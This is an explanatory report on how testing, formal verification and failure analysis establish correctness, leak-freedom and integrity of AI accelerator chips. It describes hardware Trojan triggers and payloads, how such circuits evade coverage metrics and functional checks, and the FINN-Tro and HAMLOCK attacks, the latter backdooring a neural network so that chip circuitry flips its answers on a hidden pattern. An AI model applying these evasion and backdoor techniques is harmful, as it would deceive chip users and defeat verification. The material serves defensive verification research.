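# Testing, formal verification and physical failure analysis of AI accelerator chips: what each can establish about correctness and leakage

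## What has to be true of an AI chip for it to be trusted?

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do the matrix arithmetic of neural networks quickly. The best-known kinds are NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Whoever runs a model on such a chip relies on it to compute the right numbers, keep the model and its users' data private, and contain no maliciously added circuits. Nobody can confirm this by looking at the chip, because it has too many transistors to check. NVIDIA says Rubin, a GPU it described in July 2026, has 336 billion.

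Engineers therefore check chips indirectly. They simulate a design before manufacture and prove mathematical statements about it. They feed test patterns to finished chips and measure the power that working chips draw. When a chip malfunctions, a failure analysis laboratory may locate the defect, often destroying the chip in the process. The most drastic check is delayering, which means removing a chip's layers one at a time and photographing each with a scanning electron microscope (SEM).

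Nearly all of these checks compare the item being examined with a golden reference, the engineering term for something the examiner has decided to trust. The check is only as reliable as this reference, which can be a design file, a software model or another chip. Who supplies the reference depends on how the chip is made.

### From specification to server

A chip starts as a specification, a document that describes what the chip should do. Designers then write RTL (register-transfer level), the source code of a digital chip, which describes how data moves between registers on each tick of the clock. A register is a small store that holds a value until the next tick. A single line of RTL can describe a multiplier, such as `p <= a * b`, which stores the product of a and b in register p at the next tick.

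Synthesis software translates the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. For 16-bit numbers, that one line becomes well over a thousand gates. Place-and-route software positions the gates, each in the form of a standard cell (a ready-made small circuit, such as a NAND gate), and draws the wires. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer, which the design company sends to the factory, often as a GDSII file.

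The factory, or foundry, turns the layout into masks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer, and uses them to print the layers in turn onto a silicon wafer. A wafer holds many copies of the chip. Testers probe the copies, and a saw then cuts the wafer into dies. A packaging company mounts the good dies on a base together with stacks of memory. After another round of tests, a contract manufacturer builds the package into a server.

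NVIDIA designs its chips and hires other companies to manufacture them. NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung as memory suppliers, and Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet among the contractors that assemble, test and package the final products. NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), an interview with the company's operations chief, adds the assembly and testing firms SPIL, King Yuan Electronics and Amkor. SPIL and King Yuan were already assembling and testing NVIDIA's chips more than two decades ago.

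The goods also travel between these companies. In July, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* that every die made in Arizona for Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, still went to Taiwan for packaging.

The company that designs an accelerator has the final say over the design, but some of the work comes from other companies. Chip designers commonly license finished blocks, such as memory controllers, and often take their standard cells from the foundry's library. They also use synthesis and layout software from specialist vendors. NVIDIA tells its investors that it has licensed technology from third parties and expects to continue doing so.

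### The parts of an accelerator

Rubin, for example, consists of two dies joined by a fast link, each about as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure. Most of the arithmetic happens in 896 matrix units, which multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. NVIDIA calls these units Tensor Cores. Each of the chip's 224 larger processors contains four Tensor Cores, alongside registers and other fast on-chip memory, and all the processors share a large cache.

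A large model does not fit in on-chip memory, so its parameters (the numbers set by training) are stored in external memory, which consists of stacks of separate memory chips inside the same package and holds up to 288 gigabytes. According to NVIDIA, the links out of the package carry 3,600 gigabytes per second to other GPUs, 1,800 to the central processor, and up to 256 to the host computer over standard PCIe. The Rubin platform encrypts these links because data moving through them is outside the die that computed it.

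The matrix units and memories consist of a few patterns repeated many times, so testers can find a faulty copy by comparing its output with that of its neighbours. The control circuits are smaller and far less regular. Some are small processors that run firmware, the low-level software that the maker supplies for the chip's internal use. A security processor is a region set apart to hold secret keys. It typically checks the maker's signature on the firmware at start-up, and it can sign a statement of what is running on the chip, which is called attestation.

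Many of the security experts interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) favoured such dedicated regions because they are simpler to secure. Attestation still needs a reference to compare against. On the Rubin platform, NVIDIA lets customers check that chips, firmware and drivers match known-good measurements that it supplies. A match is good evidence that nobody has swapped the firmware, but it is no evidence about the transistors, because the hardware under suspicion produces the attestation itself.

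### Correct, leak-free, unmodified

People who say that a chip is trustworthy may have any of three claims in mind, and the claims need separate evidence.

A chip is correct if it does what its specification prescribes. If f is the specified function and C is the chip's behaviour, this means that C(x) = f(x) for every permitted input x. Because a chip has memory, x has to stand for the whole history of inputs, not just the latest one, which is a large part of why nobody can test every case.

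A chip is leak-free if secrets have no effect on anything an observer can see. Split the input into a public part p and a secret part s, and let O(p, s) be everything the observer sees. The chip is leak-free if O(p, s) = O(p, s′) for any two secrets s and s′, a property computer scientists call non-interference. O includes the chip's ordinary outputs and may also include side channels, which are unintended paths by which information escapes, such as timing, power use or electromagnetic emission. A chip can therefore be leak-free to an observer with a network connection but not to one with a probe on the power supply. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) lists model parameters, sensitive activations (the intermediate values of a computation) and privileged control paths among the things to protect in an accelerator.

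A chip is unmodified if nobody has deliberately changed its circuitry between the reference design and the finished product. This claim is about the chip's structure and history and does not depend on the function f. Accidental defects also make a chip differ from its design, so an inspector who finds a missing wire may not be able to tell whether sabotage or a dust particle caused it.

Some of these claims can be true of a chip while others are false. Suppose a multiplier finishes early whenever one of its operands is zero. Every product is correct and the factory built the circuit exactly as designed, but someone who times the chip can estimate how many of the secret activations are zero. Now suppose the multiplier always takes the same time, but its designer has mistaken the rounding rule. The factory reproduces the mistake in every chip, so the chips are unmodified and leak nothing through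 their timing, but they give wrong answers. Or suppose a factory employee thins one wire so that it will burn out after two years. The chip has been sabotaged, even though today it computes correctly and leaks nothing.

A designer's backdoor is the example that matters most for a buyer. Suppose the RTL contains a circuit that opens all of memory to any program that presents a certain secret number. Synthesis turns the circuit into gates, the layout includes them, and the foundry manufactures them. A laboratory could then compare every wire of the finished chip with the layout and find a perfect match. This would rule out tampering after the design was finished, but it would not reveal the backdoor, because the layout contains it too.

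A chip that faithfully copies its design can be insecure even if nobody intended it to be. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in two kinds of security features made by Intel and AMD, confidential computing (running programs on data that even the machine's operator cannot read) and hardware roots of trust.

### Triggers and payloads

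A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry. Most published examples have a trigger, which detects some condition, and a payload, which does the damage once the condition occurs. *AdaTest* (2022) gives about the simplest example possible, with one AND gate as the trigger and one XOR gate as the payload. The AND gate takes a few signals as inputs and outputs 1 only when all of them are 1. The XOR gate sits in the path of a data bit d and outputs d XOR t, where t is the trigger's output, so the bit flips only when t is 1.

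*Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2022) describes two types of trigger that account for nearly all published designs. A combinational trigger fires when a particular pattern of bits is present at one moment. A sequential trigger contains memory and fires after a particular series of values, such as 1, 0, 1 on three successive clock ticks. The payload can be anything the attacker has room to build. In an accelerator, it might corrupt a result, copy parameters to an outgoing link, or give an ordinary program the privileges of the firmware.

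As *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) points out, a chip containing a Trojan can still pass a normal functional test if the trigger needs a rare condition. A combinational trigger that depends on 64 signals fires on one pattern out of 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. If all patterns are equally likely, a tester who applies a billion of them per second would take 585 years on average to hit the right one, but the attacker needs to send it only once. A careful attacker also keeps the Trojan off the slowest path through the circuit, as *AdaTest* notes, so that it barely affects the chip's timing, power draw or emissions. Inspectors use these side channels to look for Trojans.

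Some sabotage has no trigger. The thinned wire in the earlier example is at work from the first day.

### Who is under suspicion

How much a passed check establishes depends on whom the examiner suspects. In the mildest threat model, the maker is honest and the faults are accidents. A designer misreads the specification, a speck of dust breaks a wire, or a transistor comes out slow or wears out in a hot server. Nobody designed these faults to evade the tests, so a test set that catches most modelled faults should catch most real ones, provided the model resembles real defects. The faults it misses can cause silent data corruption, a wrong result that raises no error. The examiner can use all the maker's files as references, since nobody has falsified them.

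Trust is harder to establish if the designer is honest but the factory, or someone who handles the files and wafers in transit, is malicious. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) assume that the design is clean when it leaves the design house, which makes the layout a golden reference for the finished chip. An interceptor could then alter the layout file on its way to the foundry, or a single employee with access to files could alter it inside the foundry without the rest of the factory knowing. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) distinguishes between adding, substituting and removing circuitry. Adding is laborious because the attacker has to find empty space on the chip for the new gates and then wire them to a signal worth attacking.

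A foundry that is malicious as a whole has far more freedom. It can even change the doping of individual transistors (the impurities that set their electrical behaviour) while leaving the visible shapes nearly unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defence exists against an unrestricted attacker, and they study only attackers who swap one standard cell for another from the same library. Any claim to detect foundry Trojans depends on some restriction of this kind and should state it.

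In the third threat model, the Trojan is inserted during design. *Contrastive Graph Convolutional Networks for Hardware Trojan Detection* lists four possible sources: the vendor of a licensed block, a compromised design tool, an outside firm that did part of the design, and an insider on the team. The layout can't serve as a reference here, because it already contains the Trojan. The design has to be checked against the specification or a general rule such as "this key must never influence that output". *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018) considers a company that has bought blocks without seeing how they work inside and wants to check them before manufacture. It excludes Trojans inserted by the foundry, which can be found only by checking the finished chip. Dorschel and colleagues, by contrast, exclude Trojans inserted at the design stage.

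Together, the two kinds of work could guard against a dishonest supplier and a dishonest foundry, provided an honest design company carries out the checks. If the design company itself is suspect, the buyer has to do the checking, but normally has neither the RTL nor the layout.

Attackers may also cooperate. A foundry that adds a circuit is less likely to be caught if the firm testing the chips has agreed to overlook it. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, proposes a metric for how severe a threat becomes when adversaries work together. Trust has to extend furthest when rival states want to rely on the same chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that they would need confidence in every company along the supply chain.

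For each of the main methods, the table lists the step it examines and the reference it needs. If the reference comes from the party under suspicion, a pass does not count in that party's favour.

| Method | What it examines | Reference it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | RTL or netlist, before manufacture | A specification or software model that gives the expected outputs |
| Formal proof of correctness | RTL, or a netlist against its RTL | Written properties or a reference model |
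| Formal proof about information flow | RTL or netlist | A statement of which data are secret and what an observer can see |
| Factory test | Dies on the wafer and finished packages | Expected responses, computed from the netlist |
| Testing in service | Chips at work in servers | Known right answers, or the results of another chip |
| Firmware attestation | Firmware and drivers on a running chip | Measurements supplied by the maker |
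| Side-channel measurement, for leaks | A working chip | No golden chip; the examiner compares runs with different data |
| Side-channel measurement, for Trojans | A working chip | Usually a chip believed to be good, or a simulation of one |
| Failure analysis | A chip with a known or suspected fault | The layout and netlist, and often a good chip of the same type |
| Delayering and SEM imaging | A few sample chips, which do not survive | The layout file |

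## What can simulation find before a chip is made?

A simulator is a program that runs a chip's RTL on an ordinary computer. It stores the value of every register, uses the RTL to compute what each register will hold after the next clock tick, updates them all, and repeats. At this stage, designers can fix a mistake by editing a text file. After manufacture, fixing the same mistake can require a new set of masks and months of delay, so designers find as many bugs as they can in simulation.

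### How a simulation catches a bug

To test the multiplier `p <= a * b` from earlier, an engineer writes a testbench, a program that feeds inputs (the stimulus) to the design and reads its outputs. The testbench sets a to 12 and b to 11, advances the clock by one tick and reads p. It then compares p with the right answer, 132, which comes from a reference model, ordinary software that computes what the specification requires. If the two differ, the simulator reports a mismatch, and the engineer can look up the value of any signal on any tick to find the cause.

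The reference model can be wrong too. If one person misreads the rounding rule and writes both the RTL and the model, both will give the same wrong result and the test will pass. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, uses third-party C libraries as the reference for some of its cryptographic blocks, which makes a shared misreading less likely. For processors, CHIPS Alliance's *Verification* describes a generator that writes random chains of instructions. The processor's RTL and an independent software simulator both execute them, and any difference between their states counts as an error.

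Random inputs can test cases that nobody thought to pick by hand, but purely random ones are often illegal or unlikely to reveal a bug. Engineers therefore use constrained-random stimulus, in which a computer draws inputs at random under rules that keep them legal and favour edge cases such as zero, infinity and the largest representable number. OpenTitan runs each of its random tests every night with 100 different seeds, the starting numbers that determine the draws.

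Engineers also write assertions, rules that the simulator checks as it runs. For example, an assertion might require that a full buffer never accept more data. An assertion catches the error where it happens, perhaps thousands of clock cycles before a wrong number reaches an output.

Simulation tests the RTL rather than a physical chip, and even correct hardware behaves differently from the simulation in places. When a real chip powers up, a register may hold an unknown value, either 0 or 1, which simulators mark as X. If an X reaches an `if` statement, a classic RTL simulation takes the `else` branch and continues with a definite value, which can hide a bug. OpenTitan turns on a stricter mode that passes the X along and increases running time by less than 10%.

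### Deciding when to stop

Random testing can continue indefinitely, so engineers use coverage measures to decide when to stop. The simulator can measure code coverage automatically by recording which lines ran, which bits changed from 0 to 1 and back, which branches and combinations of conditions occurred, and which states each control circuit visited. For functional coverage, engineers list situations that matter, such as a write arriving while a buffer is full, and the simulator records which of them occurred.

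OpenTitan's manual uses a single AND gate to show why a project needs both code coverage and functional coverage. Testing the gate with inputs 00 and 11 brings code coverage to 100%, because both inputs and the output have each been 0 and 1. An OR gate would give the same outputs in these two tests. A functional coverage list can require tests of all four input pairs, which would distinguish the gates. But the list includes only the cases someone wrote down, so every case on it can be tested while part of the design never runs.

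Even 100% coverage is usually calculated after some items have been excluded. OpenTitan lets engineers exclude unreachable code, unsupported features, and low-risk items that are "prohibitively hard to hit". The designer has to approve each exclusion. According to the manual, reaching 90% is easy but covering the rest is hard.

In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5% of respondents working on custom chips reported that their first silicon was a success, down from 14.4% in 2024. The others needed at least one more manufacturing round before production. The survey covered 604 people, 320 of whom worked on custom chips, and GPU and AI accelerator projects were well represented. Logic errors remain a major cause of the extra rounds, but respondents also blamed firmware, power, clocking and security, so the 5% figure doesn't measure simulation alone. Verification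 takes up about half of project time, and companies are now automating some of it. NVIDIA is the first customer of ChipStack, an AI agent from the design-software company Cadence that verifies chip designs autonomously.

### Simulators, emulators and silicon

Simulation is slow because a chip performs many operations at once, while a computer simulating it has to work through them a few at a time. *Manticore* (Emami, Pourghannad and colleagues, 2023) puts the fastest software simulators at 1,000 to 1,000,000 ticks per second, more than a thousand times slower than hardware. For large designs, *GSIM* (2025) gives a typical speed of a few thousand ticks per second. Adding processors gives a limited speedup because they have to keep exchanging values. *Parendi* (2024), which spreads a simulation across the many cores of an AI chip made by Graphcore, ran about 2.8 times as fast on average as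 a standard simulator on a server.

Emulation is much faster. It usually starts with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of small logic cells and switchable wires that can be configured to act as whatever circuit the user loads. Engineers compile the RTL for one FPGA or split it across many, and the design then runs in hardware, though much more slowly than the finished chip. Cadence sells an FPGA-based system called Protium, mainly for running software on the unfinished design. Its other system, Palladium, uses custom processors and gives engineers a better view of the signals. *GSIM* notes that large emulators are extremely expensive, and *ARMOR* (2026) lists limited capacity and long compile times as drawbacks of FPGA prototypes.

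These machines can hold designs of up to 48 billion gates, according to Shah (2025) in *Cadence to Power the Fourth Industrial Revolution in Collaboration with NVIDIA*. Shah also writes that both systems played a key role in verifying Blackwell, which has 208 billion transistors. NVIDIA confirms that its engineers used both.

Ganpati, Tamura and Young (2026) report in *Broadening the Adoption of Hardware-Assisted Verification with Next Generation Emulation Appliance* that the Taiwanese company Skymizer ran Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on the RTL of its AI chip. Producing two tokens (word fragments) took 5.2 days in simulation and 20 minutes on a Palladium emulator. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Skymizer expected simulation to take 77 days, while the emulator took 36 minutes. These are a vendor's figures, but they fit the speeds given on the same slides of 1,000 to 10,000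 ticks per second for simulation and about a million for emulation.

A finished chip running at 1 GHz goes through a billion clock ticks in a second, and an emulator is still about a thousand times slower. Cadence (2025) announced as a breakthrough that it could analyse the power use of billion-gate AI designs over billions of ticks within a few hours.

### How far exhaustive testing goes

A simulation can try every possible input to a small enough circuit. A multiplier for two 8-bit numbers has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 input combinations, and trying one per tick at 10,000 ticks per second takes about seven seconds. If the multiplier has no memory, passing every test is as good as a proof that the RTL gives the right product for every input. AI accelerators do much of their arithmetic in 8-bit or even 4-bit formats, so this method covers a useful part of the chip.

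Testing the multipliers does not cover the addition of the products. A fused multiply-add computes a × b + c in one step, and with three 32-bit operands it has 2⁹⁶ cases. The matrix units of an accelerator typically compute dot products, such as a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃ + a₄b₄ + c. With eight 8-bit values and a 32-bit running total c, the inputs have 96 bits, so there are again 2⁹⁶ cases, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Testing the multipliers and adders separately helps with the multipliers, but adding two 32-bit numbers already has 2⁶⁴ cases.

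The table assumes one case per tick. For the triggers, it gives the average wait with random inputs.

| Task | Ticks | Simulator, 10 kHz | Emulator, 1 MHz | Chip, 1 GHz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs of 8-bit numbers | 65,536 | 7 seconds | 0.07 seconds | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 24-bit trigger | 17 million | 28 minutes | 17 seconds | 17 milliseconds |
| All pairs of 16-bit numbers | 4.3 billion | 5 days | 72 minutes | 4.3 seconds |
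| 64-bit trigger | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 58 million years | 585,000 years | 585 years |
| 32-bit multiply-add, or the dot product above | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ years | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ years | 2.5 trillion years |

A rare error can escape when exhaustive testing is impossible. A well-known example is the Pentium division bug of 1994. Intel's Pentium processor calculated quotients a few bits at a time, using a table to look up each step, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Most divisions didn't use those entries, but dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician in Virginia, found the bug while adding the reciprocals of prime numbers.

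Intel estimated that one in nine billion random pairs of operands gave an inaccurate result, and that a typical spreadsheet user would encounter the error once every 27,000 years. IBM replied that it could be once every 24 days, because the numbers people type into spreadsheets are not random. Intel eventually replaced the chips on request and took a $475 million charge.

Random divisions trigger the Pentium division bug about once in nine billion tries. A division took up to 39 clock cycles, so simulating that many at 10,000 cycles per second would take more than a year, while the finished 66 MHz chip needs about an hour and a half. Targeted tests would have helped more than longer simulation. Tim Coe and Ping Tak Peter Tang proved in 1995 that the bug can occur only if the divisor's leading bits match one of five patterns followed by six ones. About one random divisor in 205 does, so tests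 confined to those divisors would have hit the bug about once in 44 million divisions, or two days of simulation. But someone would first have had to suspect that part of the division lookup table.

An error this rare matters more in an accelerator than in a spreadsheet, because a chip that does 10¹⁵ multiplications per second would produce a one-in-nine-billion error about 110,000 times a second. Formal proof, which covers all operands at once, has since become a standard tool for arithmetic circuits.

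### Looking for a trigger

The Pentium bug was rare by accident, but someone who designs a hardware Trojan can make its trigger as rare as they like. Each bit added to the trigger doubles the average time random inputs take to hit it. A 24-bit trigger takes 17 million ticks on average, which is 17 milliseconds on a 1 GHz chip and almost five hours in a simulation that runs 1,000 ticks per second. A tester who wants to be 95% sure of hitting it needs about three times as long.

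In *VeriChat*, Saha, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that answers questions about hardware security and runs verification tools on a design. They tested it on a small block from an encryption circuit, into which they had inserted a Trojan. When three particular bytes arrive in order, the circuit starts to leak the secret key through a status light, one bit per tick. With random bytes, the chance of this sequence is 1 in 2²⁴ per valid tick.

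VeriChat found the leak by inspecting the design and then running a targeted simulation, rather than by random search. After a clean syntax check, it synthesised the design and noticed seven one-bit registers that the block didn't need, one of them named `trojan_armed`. It then wrote a testbench with twelve random bytes, a near miss and finally the exact trigger. The testbench replaced any trigger bytes that came up among the random ones. The simulation was useful for confirming that a suspicious circuit leaks, but it didn't discover the trigger, which was already in the testbench and is written out in the uploaded source code. A formal tool then confirmed the leak in a final stage. Help Net Security's *A hardware security AI assistant that checks chips for hidden backdoors* reports that the same team designed, planted and found the Trojan.

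Brute force would have worked here. A block this small might simulate at close to a million ticks per second, and at that speed the average wait for the trigger would be 17 seconds, compared with 585,000 years for an eight-byte trigger. In either case, the testbench would also have to monitor the status light, which it would not do if it compared only the block's normal output with a reference.

### Why full coverage does not rule out a Trojan

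Coverage reports can help find a Trojan, mostly when they show incomplete coverage. If a random test sends a million bytes into the VeriChat block, it will produce the first trigger byte about 3,900 times and the first two in order about 15 times, but it has only about a 6% chance of producing all three in order. The report will then probably list a state that the circuit never entered, and an engineer who investigates that state will find the Trojan.

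The trouble starts when the Trojan does not show up as a gap. Consider this line of RTL:

`assign q = d ^ (a == K);`

This `assign` statement flips the data bit d whenever a equals the secret number K. According to OpenTitan's manual, line coverage always lists `assign` statements as covered, so the line counts as tested even if a never equals K. Recording every internal bit would show that the comparison was never true. But OpenTitan collects this data only at the inputs and outputs of blocks, because reaching 100% coverage inside them is very difficult and not particularly useful for finding ordinary bugs.

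Functional coverage does not help either, because engineers derive the list of behaviors to cover from the specification, which does not include the Trojan. A malicious designer can also get the unvisited state excluded from coverage by describing it as unreachable or low-risk, because the designer is the one who approves the exclusion.

More fundamentally, coverage records which parts of a design have run, but a Trojan depends on a particular combination or history of values. Tests can run every line and change every bit without producing that combination or history. Full coverage is therefore decent evidence that the engineers have exercised the behaviour they planned, but very little evidence about whether someone else has added a Trojan.

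### Checks that miss the history, or half of the system

Some checks are much weaker than the simulations described above. FINN is an open-source tool that turns a neural network into an accelerator design for FPGAs. According to FINN's *Functional Verification*, users can compare the network's behaviour before and after each transformation, first in Python, then in C++, and finally in RTL simulation. But the comparison is optional, and the settings in FINN's *Builder* provide for only one input file and one expected-output file.

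*FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) demonstrated an attack that FINN's check misses. It assumes that an attacker controls part of the tool and makes it add a small circuit to the accelerator's last layer. The circuit counts inputs and starts to interfere after a set number, while the neural network itself stays unchanged. FINN's check tries a single input and resets the design each time, so the count never reaches that number. On a real FPGA, the six versions of the attack lowered accuracy on two image-recognition tasks by 0.9 to 82.8 percentage points.

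The experiment is better evidence about FINN's built-in check than about testing in general. The worst version left the accelerator at about 10% accuracy on ten classes, no better than guessing, and anyone who tried a few dozen images on the finished device would notice. The count was set to five, but Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker could choose a larger number. The speeds above would then matter. Their larger accelerator needs about 50,000 ticks per image, so a million images take eight minutes on the FPGA but 58 days in a simulation at 10,000 ticks per second.

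Sending more inputs without a reset would narrow this gap, but it would do less against the attack described in *HAMLOCK* (Amgain, Lobo and colleagues, 2026), which is split between the model and the chip. The attacker slightly alters the model so that at most a few of its neurons give unusually high values when a small pattern appears in an image. A circuit in the chip detects those values and changes the model's answer.

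Checking only the model reveals nothing wrong with its answers. Run on its own, the altered model put at most 0.6% of the images with the pattern into the attacker's chosen class, and two standard detectors of tampered models never flagged it. With the altered hardware, it put 93% to 100% of those images into that class. Testing the chip with a different model will probably never produce the values that trigger the circuit.

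Amgain and colleagues argue that ordinary logic testing of the chip is impractical because a neural network has too many internal states, but they did not run any hardware tests to check this. They applied two detectors to the complete system, using only its inputs and outputs, and neither did better than chance. The attack targets custom chips for small devices, and general-purpose GPUs are outside the paper's scope.

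Simulating the actual model on the actual RTL and comparing every result with a software run would expose the attack if a test image contained the pattern. However, the tester does not know the pattern, and simulating a large model is slow, as Skymizer's two tokens show. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, Swarup Bhunia, one of the paper's co-authors, recommends inspecting the manufactured silicon for malicious circuits and monitoring the model's internal behaviour while it runs.

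## What does a formal proof of correctness cover?

Simulation checks only the inputs that engineers chose or a random generator produced. Formal verification proves that a model of the design has a stated property for every permitted input, so engineers don't have to guess which inputs trigger a bug. But they do have to state the property exactly, and the proof may need more computing time than is available.

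Equivalence checking proves that two descriptions of a circuit, such as its RTL and its netlist, always give the same outputs. Model checking proves that a circuit with memory never breaks a given rule. Both methods are mostly automated. In theorem proving, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called a kernel checks every step.

### One query for every input

When a circuit adds two binary numbers, each column adds the bits a and b and the carry c from the column to its right. It passes on a carry of its own if at least two of the three are 1. The specification of that carry is:

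s = (a AND b) OR (a AND c) OR (b AND c)

A designer might write this instead:

r = (a AND b) OR (c AND (a XOR b))

An equivalence checker compares them by building a circuit that outputs s XOR r, which is 1 exactly when s and r differ. It then passes the circuit to a SAT solver, a program that either finds values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. Here, the solver looks for values of a, b and c that make the output 1.

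The solver does not have to try all eight combinations. If a and b are equal, a XOR b is 0 and both formulas give a, whatever c is. If a and b differ, a AND b is 0 and both formulas give c. The two formulas therefore always give the same result, and the solver reports that the query is unsatisfiable. If the designer had typed AND in place of XOR, the solver would have returned a counterexample, such as a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, where s is 1 and r is 0.

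A 64-bit adder with a carry input has 2¹²⁹ input combinations, but checking that two designs match is still easy. The tool proves that their first carries are equal, uses that to prove that the second carries are equal, and continues column by column. Engineers also use SMT solvers, which extend SAT solvers with rules for whole numbers, floating-point values and other data.

A solver can also check whether q ever differs from d in the Trojan line from the previous section, `assign q = d ^ (a == K);`. It finds a = K almost at once, because the condition a == K fixes every bit of a. Random tests would almost certainly miss a 64-bit K. But the solver can run this check only if somebody has specified that q should equal d.

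### Circuits with memory

Bounded model checking handles registers by copying the circuit once for each clock tick, up to a chosen bound, and feeding the register values of each copy into the next. The solver then searches all input sequences within the bound, so it finds any violation there but gives no information about later ticks. The formula grows with every copy, which limits the bound. *Boosting the Bounds of Symbolic QED for Effective Pre-Silicon Verification* (Ganesan and Nuthakki, 2019) cites a study in which a model checker took 24 hours to cover about 30 ticks of a large multicore chip, or about 30 nanoseconds of operation at 1 GHz.

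Unbounded proofs use induction. Take a 3-bit counter that starts at 0, goes up by 1 on every tick and returns to 0 after 5. The rule to prove is that it never reaches 7. The solver assumes that the rule holds now and looks for a way to break it on the next tick. It finds one, because a counter at 6 would go to 7, even though this counter never reaches 6. The engineer has to prove a stronger rule, that the counter never exceeds 5. This is true at the start, and from any value up to 5 the next value is also at most 5, so one query proves the rule for every future tick. Such a rule is called an invariant. Tools can often find invariants for small circuits, but on large ones the search may never finish.

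Theorem proving can cover a whole family of circuits, whereas a model checker usually has to verify each size separately. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof about a carry-skip adder, which divides its operands into blocks of bits. If the two operands differ at every bit position in a block, their bits in that block add up to 2ᵇ − 1, where b is the block's width. A carry then leaves the block exactly when one enters it, so the circuit can forward the carry without waiting for the addition. This generalises the case above in which a and b differ. The proof holds for every block width and any number of blocks.

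### Why multipliers defeat solvers

A binary multiplier works like long multiplication on paper. Each bit of one operand produces a row, and the circuit adds up the rows. Multiplying two double-precision numbers, which have 53 significant bits each, produces 2,809 bits to add. Designers regroup the rows and add them in whatever order is fastest, while the reference model usually adds them in a simple order. The circuit's intermediate sums then have no counterparts in the reference model, so a checker can't compare the two signal by signal as it does for an adder. It has to check the multiplication as a whole, and the effort tends to grow very rapidly with the width of the operands.

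*Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026) calls this the "multiplier wall" and reports that automated solvers encounter it on the fused multiply-add, a × b + c. The project gives the smaller problems to an SMT solver and proves the larger ones in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one step, it compares two designs so that the multiplier cancels out and the solver does not have to reason about how the product is computed.

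### What counts as the right answer

Two whole numbers have only one correct product, but a sum of floating-point numbers depends on how the circuit computes it. Floating-point formats keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. With three significant decimal digits, adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. Adding the small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101.

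Proving a matrix unit correct requires an exact definition of the correct result. The IEEE 754 standard defines the result of each single operation, but NVIDIA's Tensor Cores add several products at once and do not follow the standard in the low-precision formats used for AI. Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* that NVIDIA's programming manual does not specify the accumulation order or rounding.

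Valpey and colleagues worked out such a rule for three generations of GPUs. On the two older ones, Volta and Turing, a dot product takes these steps:

1. Multiply four pairs of 16-bit numbers exactly.
2. Find the largest exponent among the four products and the running total c.
3. Shift the digits of the other terms to the right until all five line up, and discard whatever falls off the end.
4. Add the terms as whole numbers, with three spare bits at the top for carries.
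5. Rescale the sum and cut it to length.

Ampere, the next generation, adds eight products and keeps one more bit when it lines them up.

To choose between two possible behaviours, Valpey and colleagues wrote both as formulas, used a solver to find inputs that would give different results, and ran those inputs on a GPU. Most queries took less than a second with the solver cvc5. One test corrected an earlier finding that the hardware rounds towards zero. Rounding 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰ towards zero should give 2 − 2⁻²³, the next 32-bit number below 2. The GPU returned 2 because the alignment step had already discarded the 2⁻⁴⁰.

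Earlier tests had found evidence for only two of the three carry bits. The solver took 73 seconds to find inputs that required the third, and proved that a fourth would make no difference. For Ampere, with nine terms to add, neither of two solvers could answer the corresponding question in six hours. That query concerned a short mathematical model of one dot product, which is far simpler than the circuit.

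Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, object that such queries can only distinguish between behaviours that somebody has already thought of, so they also compared their models with real GPUs on random inputs. They report that the V100, a Volta chip, can treat equal products differently. Adding 2⁻²³ twice to 1.5 × 1.5 gave 2.25 + 2⁻²², but adding it twice to 1 × 2.25 gave 2.25. The chip stores the first product in a form that leaves room for one more low-order bit.

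| GPU | Input format | Products added at once | Fractional bits kept in alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 16-bit | 4 | 23 |
| A100 | 16-bit | 8 | 24 |
| H100 and B200 | 16-bit | 16 | 25 |
| L40S | 8-bit | 16 | 13 |
| H100, native 8-bit unit | 8-bit | 32 | 13 |
| B200, native 8-bit unit | 8-bit | 32 | 25 |

The number of products matters because a long dot product takes several rounds, and the chip cuts off digits after each round. Even on a single chip, the answer can depend on the instruction. One H100 instruction sends 8-bit numbers through the 16-bit unit, which keeps 25 fractional bits, while another uses the native 8-bit unit, which keeps 13. AMD's chips follow different rules. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) describes an additional rounding step that was discovered when random test results didn't match the model.

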